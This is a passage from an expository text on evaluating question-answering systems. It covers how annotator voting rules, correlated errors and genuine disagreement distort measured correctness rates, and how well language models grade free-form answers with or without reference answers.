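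People agree least about answers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *STRIVE* with sentences that differ in one word. In their example, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible). Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics each rated 120 such sentences and disagreed most about the ones near the middle. The best language model that Baghel and colleagues tested as a judge had trouble there too, and classified only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences correctly.

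A yes-or-no question forces annotators to choose a cutoff within this middle region, and they choose different ones. In the study by Hagiri and colleagues, annotators rejected 6.8% of scenarios on average, but the most lenient rejected 2.4% and the strictest 21.5%. Part of this spread may be due to the products, which differed across the five groups of annotators.

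## From annotators' votes to a correctness rate

If three annotators judge an answer and only two accept it, the researcher has to decide whether it counts as correct. A *unanimity rule* counts an answer as correct only if every annotator accepts it, while a *majority rule* requires more than half to accept it. A researcher could also count any answer that at least one annotator accepts. The choice of rule can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

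### Three rules for the same votes

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct. Three workers judge each answer independently, and each worker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any study.)

Under unanimity, a correct answer needs three acceptances, which has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. For a wrong answer, the probability is 0.2³ = 0.008. The reported rate is:

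0.4 × 0.729 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.296

Under a majority rule, an answer also passes if exactly two workers accept it, which can happen in three ways. A correct answer passes with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and a wrong one with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104. The reported rate is:

0.4 × 0.972 + 0.6 × 0.104 = 0.451

If a single vote is enough, an answer fails only when all three workers reject it. A correct answer passes with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The reported rate is:

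0.4 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0.488 = 0.692

| Rule | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Reported rate | Share of passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker only | 90.0% | 20.0% | 48.0% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 72.9% | 0.8% | 29.6% | 98% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 10.4% | 45.1% | 86% |
| Any vote | 99.9% | 48.8% | 69.2% | 58% |

Unanimity is a good way to collect answers that are almost certainly correct, but it underestimates how many answers are correct. The majority rule comes closest to the true 40% here. It is less accurate for a weak model, because more of the answers are wrong and the majority accepts some of them. If only 10% of the answers were correct, the majority rule would give an estimate of 19.1% and unanimity 8.0%.

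Adding workers improves the majority rule but makes the unanimity rule worse. With five workers, the majority rule gives a correctness rate of 43.1% and unanimity gives 23.6%. With ten, unanimity gives 13.9%, because even a correct answer has only about a one-in-three chance of being accepted by all ten workers.

Requiring unanimity also gives the strictest worker the most influence. If two workers each accept 95% of correct answers and a third accepts only 70%, unanimity passes 63% of correct answers and the majority rule passes 97%. The annotators in Hagiri and colleagues' study varied widely in strictness.

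The rule also affects comparisons between systems. For two models with true rates of 10% and 40%, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 points | 4.0 |
| Unanimity | 8.0% | 29.6% | 21.6 points | 3.7 |
| Majority | 19.1% | 45.1% | 26.0 points | 2.4 |
| Any vote | 53.9% | 69.2% | 15.3 points | 1.3 |

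With these workers, the unanimity rule preserves the ratio best and the majority rule preserves the gap best. All three rules rank the models correctly.

### Recovering the true rate

Let S be the share of correct answers that pass under the chosen rule, F the share of wrong answers that pass, and π the true rate. The reported rate r is:

r = πS + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (r − F) / (S − F)

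For unanimity in the example, this is (0.2964 − 0.008) / (0.729 − 0.008) = 0.40. The other two rules give the same answer.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used a correction of this kind in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* to estimate what share of text summaries crowdworkers had written with a language model's help. A classifier labelled 33.3% of the summaries as machine-written, and adjusting for its two error rates raised the estimate to 35.4%.

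The correction magnifies sampling error because it divides by S − F. In the example, the margin of error grows by a factor of about 1.2 for the majority rule, 1.4 for unanimity and 2.0 for any vote. If a weak model's reported rate falls below F, its corrected rate is negative.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula needs S and F, which few studies report. The fine-tuned GPT-2's 29% on Cosmos QA, which required unanimity, fits very different true rates depending on how strict the workers were:

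| Each worker accepts, of correct answers | Each worker accepts, of wrong answers | True rate that would give 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 39% |
| 80% | 10% | 57% |

Researchers can measure S and F by mixing answers of known quality in with the model's. Huang and colleagues already had correct and incorrect answers written by crowdworkers, and could have estimated S from the correct ones. The incorrect ones would probably give too high a value for F, because the crowdworkers were instructed to make them appealing by reusing words from the passage. GPT-2's wrong answers, such as the one about waking the blogger up early, are often easier to reject.

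### Estimating error rates from the votes

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate error rates without any answers of known quality. Their model gives each annotator a separate set of error rates and assumes that, once the true status of an item is fixed, the annotators err independently. The calculation starts from a rough guess at which answers are correct, such as the majority verdict. It then alternates between two steps:

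1. Estimate each annotator's error rates, treating the current guesses as true.
2. Recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The method works because the pattern of votes contains more information than the pass rate. In the example, the answers divide up like this:

| Acceptances out of three | Share of all answers | Probability that such an answer is correct |
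|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.6% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 24.1% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 30.8% | 0.1% |

If all workers have the same error rates, there are three unknowns: the true correctness rate, the acceptance rate for correct answers and the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The table gives three independent numbers, since its four shares add up to 100%. These are just enough to solve for the unknowns, provided that workers accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If a study publishes only the 29.6%, readers can't correct it for worker error.

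### Errors that workers share

All of these calculations assume that workers err independently, but workers may make the same mistake for the same reason. If an answer depends on knowing what "scrap friends" are, a worker who misjudges it has probably misunderstood the blogger's hobby, and others may misunderstand it too. Workers may also see the same misleading answer next to the one they are judging or consult the same language model, and several accounts may belong to one person.

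Suppose that the workers in the example vote independently on half of the answers, but on the other half two of them copy the third. Each worker still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so nothing looks unusual about any individual. The table shows the new results, along with what the correction gives if the researcher wrongly assumes independence:

| Rule | Reported, all independent | Reported, half copied | "Corrected" rate |
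|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 29.6% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Majority | 45.1% | 46.6% | 41.7% |
| Any vote | 69.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |

The true rate is still 40%. Under the unanimity rule, the correction makes the estimate less accurate, since the uncorrected figure was only about one percentage point off. The majority rule is much less sensitive to copying.

Dawid and Skene's method fails here too. It treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it would estimate that each worker accepts 95% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, and that the true correctness rate is 46%. The fit would be perfect, but it wouldn't test the assumption, because the model has three unknowns and only three numbers to fit.

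Measuring S and F for the whole panel is safer. If three workers judge answers of known quality under the same rule, any copying among them also affects their votes on those answers. In this example, unanimity would pass 81.5% of the known correct answers and 10.4% of the known wrong ones, and the formula would again give 40%.

Even this fails if the annotators' error rates differ between the systems being compared. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained evaluators on Mechanical Turk tended to focus on surface qualities such as fluency, so they may accept a wrong answer more readily when it reads well. If each worker accepted 40% of a fluent model's wrong answers instead of 20%, a true correctness rate of 40% would be measured as 33.0% under unanimity and 60.0% under the majority rule. Making a model more fluent could therefore raise its majority-rule score from 45%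 to 60% even if the number of correct answers stayed the same.

### The 94% and the 29% in Cosmos QA

Cosmos QA has two headline results that involve human votes. People scored 94.0% on the multiple-choice version, and workers accepted 29.0% of the fine-tuned GPT-2's answers. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that GPT-2 was 65 points behind people. But the figures measure different things:

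| | 94.0% | 29.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered the questions | crowdworkers | fine-tuned GPT-2 |
| Task | choose the most plausible of four options | write an answer |
| Role of the three workers | taking the test | marking the answers |
| Standard of correctness | the dataset's official answer | the workers' own view of what is plausible |
| Voting rule | majority | unanimity |

In the multiple-choice test, majority voting raises the human score because two good readers can outvote a careless one. If three workers each chose the right option 85% of the time, independently, they would score about 94% under majority rule but only 61% if all three had to be right. The 94% is the score of three workers voting together, and a typical worker probably did worse.

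Huang and colleagues had also filtered the multiple-choice questions by a similar majority vote, which removed many that a later majority would have answered incorrectly. Filtering out bad questions is sensible, but it means the 94% doesn't measure how well people answer unfiltered questions from crowdworkers.

Huang and colleagues calculate one gap, the 25.6 points between people's 94.0% and their best multiple-choice model's 68.4%. That comparison is much better because both figures are accuracy on the same kind of test, although it still compares three people with one model. Cosmos QA has no human score for generated answers under the same rule.

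### None of the above

"None of the above" means different things in the two Cosmos QA tasks. Workers judging GPT-2's answers could choose it to reject all four answers shown. In the multiple-choice test, it is one of the answer options and can be right or wrong.

In a select-all task, a worker who finds all four answers absurd would leave every box empty, and so would a worker who skips the screen. An option to reject all the answers lets the software tell these workers apart, because it can then refuse blank responses.

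It also removes the pressure to pick the least bad answer. Suppose all four answers are bad and each of three workers has to choose one. Even if they choose at random, at least two will pick the same answer 62.5% of the time, and a majority rule would count that answer as correct. Requiring all three to agree would lower this rate to 6.25%.

The "none of the above" option doesn't solve the problem for individual answers. A worker who ticks the first answer and never reads the others leaves the same record as one who reads all four and rejects three. A separate yes-or-no question about each answer would show the difference, but it takes more clicks. The option is also the quickest way to finish a screen, whether or not the worker has read the answers. In the earlier example, if each worker chose it without reading on 5% of screens, the reported rate would fall from 29.6% to 25.4% under unanimity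 and from 45.1% to 43.4% under the majority rule.

#### The option in the multiple-choice test

Huang and colleagues added "None of the above" to the test after workers had checked the questions, and it became the correct answer to 2,369 of them. At least two workers had picked the intended answer to each of these, but at least one had said that the question needed no common sense or could be answered without the passage. Replacing the intended answer with "None of the above" left three wrong answers and made the questions harder.

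If the option had appeared only in those questions, a model could have learned to choose it every time. The researchers therefore also added it as a wrong answer to a random 70% of the 33,219 ordinary questions, replacing the least challenging one. To find that answer, they used three versions of BERT to estimate how well each option followed from the passage, from the question, and from both together, and chose the wrong answer with the lowest total.

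By these numbers, "None of the above" appears in about 72% of the questions and is correct in only 9% of those. A test-taker who ignored it and guessed among the other three options would be right on 30% of these questions, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

Models handled the "None of the above" option poorly. Huang and colleagues examined 100 errors by the best model, and 14 were on questions where "None of the above" was correct. Given the model's accuracy and the share of such questions, this suggests that it got about half of them wrong, compared with three in ten of the others.

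Some of those errors may be reasonable answers. The workers who checked the questions had chosen the *most* plausible option, so they had established only that the other three were worse than the correct one. Once the correct answer is removed, "None of the above" is right only if all three remaining options are unacceptable, which the workers had not judged. For example, if the headache answer were removed from the blogger question, "She would have done some scrap thing at home" would be a sensible choice.

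Huang and colleagues left these questions out when they tested GPT-2's written answers. A model that writes its own answer has no list of options to choose from, so "None of the above" cannot be a sensible reply. It would also be useless as a reference answer, since any good answer would share almost no words with it. They could have restored the original correct answers, but workers had found that these questions could be answered without reading the passage or using common sense, which are the skills the dataset tests.

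### Choosing one option or every acceptable option

An annotator can give different results when asked for the best option than when asked for every acceptable one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call it *rating indeterminacy* when a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. A *forced-choice* task, such as the Cosmos QA multiple-choice test, makes the rater pick one. A *response-set* task, such as judging GPT-2's answers, lets the rater select every rating that seems reasonable.

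They link the two formats with a number β, the probability that a rater who chose "implausible" under forced choice would also have marked "plausible" if allowed to choose both labels. Suppose raters call 60 of 100 answers plausible and 40 implausible, and β is 0.3. In a response-set task, they would also mark "plausible" for 12 of the 40, raising the share marked "plausible" from 60% to 72%. The raters' opinions are the same in both formats, but forced choice hides their uncertainty.

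Guerdan and colleagues gave language models both kinds of instruction on 11 rating tasks. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Two models can therefore accept similar ratings and still differ greatly when they have to choose one.

In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, automatic judges chosen by their agreement with people's forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated what people might have selected in response sets, using a range of values of β. The experiments therefore show how large the effect could be, but they don't measure how people's votes change between formats.

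The first recommendation is to define the task fully, for example by adding a "maybe" option and saying exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, researchers can collect both kinds of rating on a small part of the data and use it to estimate β. In the experiments, having both kinds of rating for 100 items was almost as useful as collecting response sets for every item.

### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

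The correction formula and Dawid and Skene's model both assume that every answer is either correct or incorrect, and that an annotator who judges it otherwise has made a mistake. But when a question asks what a blogger might have done, two careful readers may disagree without either being wrong.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement of this kind is more than noise. They had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five natural language inference datasets. Workers moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

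If disagreement were just noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, but if people read the sentences in different ways, the ratings should form two or more clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted single-cluster and multi-cluster models to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had one cluster. In 20% of pairs, though, a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the ratings set aside. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

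In a further experiment, workers disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for sentences with a whole paragraph of context. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase. However, random inattention should spread the ratings out without creating separate clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Cosmos QA workers read a paragraph too, so they may disagree for similar reasons.

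When people really do disagree, the voting rule has a different meaning. Suppose that a share p of all potential workers would accept an answer. Its chance of passing is p³ under unanimity and 3p² − 2p³ under the majority rule:

| Share of people who accept the answer | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

The last row has the same numbers as the correct answers in the first example, but its 10% of rejections come from people who sincerely find the answer implausible rather than from mistakes. Three votes are not enough to distinguish the two cases, and if people sincerely disagree, there may be no true rate for the formula to recover. A researcher could instead report the average share of people who accept an answer, and could estimate it from any number of votes.

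Even a large number of votes does not show why annotators disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that annotators may all share the same uncertainty and have to pick a side, or they may be certain but understand the text differently. A single tick cannot distinguish these cases, but sliders, multiple selections or written explanations could help. For the same reason, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems should identify what caused a split as well as predict how annotators will split.

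### Counting the answers people give

Reference answers can also incorporate disagreement. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) modelled the *ProtoQA* dataset on the television game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most popular replies to a survey. They asked 100 crowdworkers to answer each of 154 questions, and two experts grouped the answers by meaning. When asked what people usually do before leaving the house for work, 43 workers mentioned showering or cleaning, 30 mentioned breakfast, 7 mentioned locking the door or grabbing keys, 4 mentioned saying goodbye and 1 mentioned praying.

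A model gives a ranked list of answers and earns points for each according to how many people gave it. The score is a percentage of the maximum possible. On these counts, a model allowed only one answer would get at most 100% (43/43) for showering, 70% (30/43) for breakfast and 9% (4/43) for saying goodbye. A program pairs each answer with at most one group, so a model gains no extra points by listing "shower", "take a shower" and "wash" separately.

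Wording matters less with 100 answers per question than with a single reference, but it still matters. When allowed one answer, GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 7.5% if the program accepted only exact matches and 20.8% if it also accepted WordNet synonyms and partial matches. People scored 78.4% either way.

ProtoQA measures how many people give an answer, which differs from how many would accept it. Only one person in 100 mentioned praying, but most would probably agree that some people do it before work. Boratko and colleagues call such rare answers very reasonable. A popularity score suits questions about typical behaviour, but in Cosmos QA it would penalise an unusual, perceptive guess about a particular blogger. Collecting 100 answers for each of Cosmos QA's thousands of test questions would also be expensive.

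### The quality of crowd judgments

Statistical corrections can do little if the workers don't read the passage. The usual safeguards are entry requirements, tests and fair pay. Huang and colleagues required the workers who wrote questions and answers to be in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, to have completed more than 5,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and to pass a qualification task. The paper does not say whether the judges of GPT-2's answers met the same requirements.

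*TuringAdvice* (2020), which evaluated machine-written advice on real people's problems, screened workers with a qualification exam, paid them at least $15 an hour and gave them feedback. Three workers compared each piece of machine advice with human advice, and a majority vote decided the result. Asking which advice is more helpful gives workers a concrete comparison to make, unlike asking whether an answer is plausible.

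Careful recruitment may not be enough for difficult judgments. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, a 2021 study by Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, as a case where expert evaluators, such as English teachers, were needed to tell human text from machine text. The survey also says that crowdworkers can rate some qualities of a text adequately but have trouble with others, such as usefulness. Judging whether a short answer fits a short passage is presumably easier than judging a whole story. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* recommends training evaluators with examples so that they know how closely to read.

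#### Workers who use language models

Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have also had to ask whether a crowdworker's response comes from a person. The 2019 Cosmos QA votes predate this problem, but a repeat of the experiment today would not. Estimates vary widely with the platform, the task and the method of detection:

| Study | Platform | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific | summaries written with a language model | about 35% |
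| *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* | an online research platform | people who said they used one for written answers | 34% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Prolific | people whose typing did not match their answers | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | people flagged for pasting text or admitting use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | the same | 83.7% |

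The 35% comes from summarising scientific abstracts, a task that suits language models unusually well. In a follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The 34% in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* relies on self-reports. The 9% comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which compared keystroke records of 928 people between May and July 2025 with the answers they submitted.

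Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They could not confirm who had used a language model, so the percentages are estimates, but the gap between 8% and 83.7% is still far too large to be chance. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so such a rate no longer guarantees careful work on Mechanical Turk.

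Software that completes surveys by itself seems to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk, and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more. Prolific's own research team ran the study, as its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says in an open letter, so the company had an interest in the result. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved, called the analysis "rigorous" in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

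Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and ticking plausible answers is a different task. It involves no text to paste and few keystrokes to record, so the main methods of detection don't work. It is also unclear whether workers who use language models would vote badly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though current language models answered the check correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, so the difference may be due to the platform. In the keystroke study on Prolific, the flagged participants did better than the others.

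When votes are combined, shared sources of error may matter more than the average quality of the votes. Three workers who consult the same language model, or three accounts with one owner, can produce a unanimous verdict that reflects only one judgment. About 41% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants, but none of their Prolific participants, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

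## Language models as graders of free-form answers

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often have a language model grade answers instead. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on estimating how uncertain a model is about its own answers. Twenty-six of the papers used a language model as the grader, 19 used overlap metrics and 6 used people, with some papers using several methods. Of the 61 papers that graded automatically, 14 checked the grades against human judgments.

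### Answer matching and reference-free judging

A language model can grade an answer with or without a reference. In *answer matching*, it reads the question, a reference answer and the candidate, and decides whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference. The reference is a known member of A(Q), the set of correct answers to the question. A *reference-free judge* has to work out whether the candidate belongs to A(Q) without a known member to compare it with. Papers often call both methods "LLM-as-a-judge".

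Answer matching is now routine in some fields. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used it in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* to grade forecasts of news events. In their example, the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the forecast is "the FBI". The two share no words, but a language model easily matches them.

Chandak and colleagues print the prompts they used for both methods. The matching prompt contains the question, the reference and the response, along with these rules:

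- The response must contain at least as much information as the reference, in any wording.
- It may be more specific, such as "Labrador" for "dog", or include additional correct answers.
- A number must be within 1% of the reference.
- The grader should check only whether the response matches, not whether it is correct.

The grader reasons step by step and then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for anything else. The first two rules resemble Bulian and colleagues' definition of equivalence. With the reference-free prompt, the grader uses the same labels to judge whether the response is correct "to the best of your knowledge". The response must also answer the question fully and not be vague.

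The two prompts should give different results on the headache question if the reference is "She would not have gotten up with a headache". A matcher that follows the rules would output 0 for the same sentence without "not", which the overlap metrics score highly. It would also output 0 for "She would go to bed and sleep better", because that answer leaves out the headache. A reference-free judge with access to the passage could accept that answer, but it would have to infer how the blogger's night might have gone.

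### Matchers and judges on examination questions

Chandak and colleagues first compared the two methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions. A rule-based program can decide reliably whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so they used its verdicts as the standard and measured each grader's agreement with it by Scott's pi:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
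| DeepSeek V3 as a reference-free judge | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the small Qwen3 model, but it graded much worse without a reference than Qwen3 did with one. A model with a reference only has to recognise the right answer, which may take no more than converting units, instead of solving the problem or finding the flaw in someone else's solution.

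No such program exists for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers hand-graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The responses came from four models, including GPT-4o. The graders used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question.

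They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without seeing the options and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept the questions that met both conditions, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came close. Reference-free judges did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong answers.

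Matching added little to the cost, and models wrote shorter responses when they saw no options, so the whole procedure cost about the same as multiple choice or less. The procedure depends on a recent grader, since Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, did not match answers well enough.

### Questions with several correct answers

The human graders in this experiment also compared answers with the reference, because they lacked the expertise to judge such questions unaided. This would normally give an unfair advantage to judges that use the same method. If a question had two correct answers and only one was the reference, a judge that rightly accepted the other would have been marked wrong. Removing questions with several correct answers makes the comparison fair, but limits the result to questions with a single correct answer.

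The filtering kept roughly three in ten of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions. DeepSeek V3 first rejected those that make no sense without their options, which left 5,500, and the human check then removed more. Law, psychology and history lost many more questions than mathematics or physics. Chandak and colleagues state that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers.

Many questions in Cosmos QA are of that kind. The headache question would fail the filter because the dataset gives it two correct answers with different content. Judging without a reference can be easier than matching against one when a question has many correct answers. If the task is to name an odd number and the reference is 7, any competent judge can see that 15 is correct, but a strict matcher has to reject it.

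On plausibility questions, the two methods are therefore likely to err in opposite directions. A matcher rejects good answers that are missing from the reference list, while a reference-free judge probably accepts too many bad ones, if it behaves as the judges did on examination questions. Grading the same answers both ways would give a rough range for the true rate. The true rate could still fall outside that range, because matchers also accept some bad answers and judges also reject some good ones.

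### Answers about passages and stories

The evidence for matching is also good for reading comprehension when the answers are short spans. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of answers from eight question-answering models and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts correlated best with the human judgments, followed by those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Exact match and F1, the usual metrics for this type of dataset, correlated less well than all three.

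Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested far more graders, 54 language models in all. They collected 1,994 answers to questions from six sources, including SQuAD 2.0 and HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three trained annotators compared each answer with the reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each model did the same task twice per answer, with the order of the reference and the candidate swapped in case it affected the score. The model gave 0, 2 or 4 points each time, and the researchers averaged the two scores and divided by 4.

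The human annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 with one another. Han and colleagues counted 27 of the 54 models as agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other, or better. The models' highest kappas were about 0.81. Newer models were not always better graders. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.88, while the chat version of GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.81. These figures pool reading comprehension with technical support questions and questions on company documents, so they are only indirect evidence about reading comprehension.

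With longer or less familiar material, graders remain better at ranking systems than at marking individual answers. *CUS-QA* (2025) contains open-ended questions about local knowledge, some of them about pictures. Language-model graders' scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.6 to 0.8 on individual answers, while Llama 3.3 70B's correlation over whole systems was above 0.95 in most conditions. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a similar result from LiteraryQA, a cleaned-up part of NarrativeQA that covers only literary works. Overlap metrics correlated weakly with human judgments there, but language models given a reference, including some small ones, ranked systems much as people did.

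Some studies measure only whether a grader gives consistent verdicts across repeated runs. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) tests question answering on film screenplays and children's stories. Its grader compares each answer with a reference in five runs, each with some randomness, and the five verdicts mostly agree. Repetition reduces random variation in the grades, but a grader that misreads an answer the same way each time will also be consistent.

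### Three validations from 2026

Three studies report very different levels of agreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots about the day's news. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) asked models to explain customs and proverbs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria.

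| Subject | Grader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | GPT-5.6 Sol, with all reference answers | three people | kappa 0.815 to 0.877 |
| News | three language models, with a reference | one another | all three agreed on 94.7% of answers |
| Igbo culture, accuracy | Gemini 2.0 Flash | one person | weighted kappa below 0.115 |
| Igbo culture, language quality | Gemini 2.0 Flash | one person | weighted kappa 0.833 |

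(Weighted kappa treats a disagreement of two points as worse than a disagreement of one.)

The news figure comes from three language models, with no human raters. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro graded 850 answers, and all three gave the same verdict on 805 of them. The choice of grader hardly affected the chatbots' measured accuracy, which ranged from 70.2% to 71.1%. This agreement does not show that people would give the same verdicts, since language models may share errors, as crowdworkers can.

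Agreement was probably high largely because the questions asked for concrete details such as a figure, a name or a place. By contrast, when Suzgun and colleagues had three similar models sort the chatbots' multiple-choice errors into eight causes, all three chose the same cause only 54.5% of the time.

Pan and colleagues' study is better evidence because people graded the same answers as the model. It also deals directly with questions that have several answers. Each question has at least two verified answers, and the grader receives all of them. It gives full credit for covering them all, partial credit for covering some, and none for covering none or endorsing a wrong value. The prompt allows paraphrases, aliases and reasonable rounding but forbids outside knowledge, so the grader never has to decide which source is right.

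For each of the four models checked, the grader and the human annotators gave the same label to between 90% and 93% of answers, and they ranked the models in the same order. The grader was slightly lenient, marking 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more answers as fully correct than the annotators did for every model. The grader that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used for list items, which also had a reference, was slightly stricter than people.

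In the Igbo study, a linguist and native speaker scored answers from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same answers. Gemini's average score was higher than the linguist's on every criterion. The two gave identical scores for language quality 90.9% of the time, but agreed little better than chance on cultural accuracy. They ranked the answers in nearly the same order on how well each suited the situation (Spearman's ρ = 0.883), but gave identical scores on that criterion only 22.1% of the time because Gemini's scores averaged 0.79 points higher.

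Gemini probably lacked the knowledge to judge the content. When it answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26.0% of its explanations fully correct. If it judged from that knowledge alone, it could not have detected many of the errors in other models' answers, though fluent language was easy to recognise.

The very low kappa partly reflects how rare good answers were. None of the seven models that Gemini judged had more than 4.5% of its explanations rated fully correct. Suppose a person accepts 3 of 100 answers, and a judge accepts the same 3 and 40 others. They agree on 60% of the answers, but the ordinary Cohen's kappa is only 0.08. Uzor and colleagues also acknowledge that, with just one human annotator, they cannot separate the judge's leniency from any unusual strictness on the linguist's part.

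The good results in the table come from graders that had complete references and short, factual answers to compare, or that were judging fluency. The bad result comes from grading explanations that require specialist knowledge to assess. How well people agree with each other also limits how well a model can agree with them. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated stories on qualities such as completeness, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters, slightly higher than a single human rater's correlation of 0.40 with the other two. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a scale of psychological depth on which people agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.72, while language models' correlation with them averaged 0.51, so the models had more room to improve.

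People may be more likely to agree with a grader if they see its verdict before judging an answer. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between its grader and people, above the 0.87 between the people themselves, but the annotators were shown the grader's verdict and decided whether it was right. In a separate random sample of answers, the kappa between the grader and people was 0.61. Asking people to grade the answers before they see any verdict avoids this problem.

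### How grading errors distort later results

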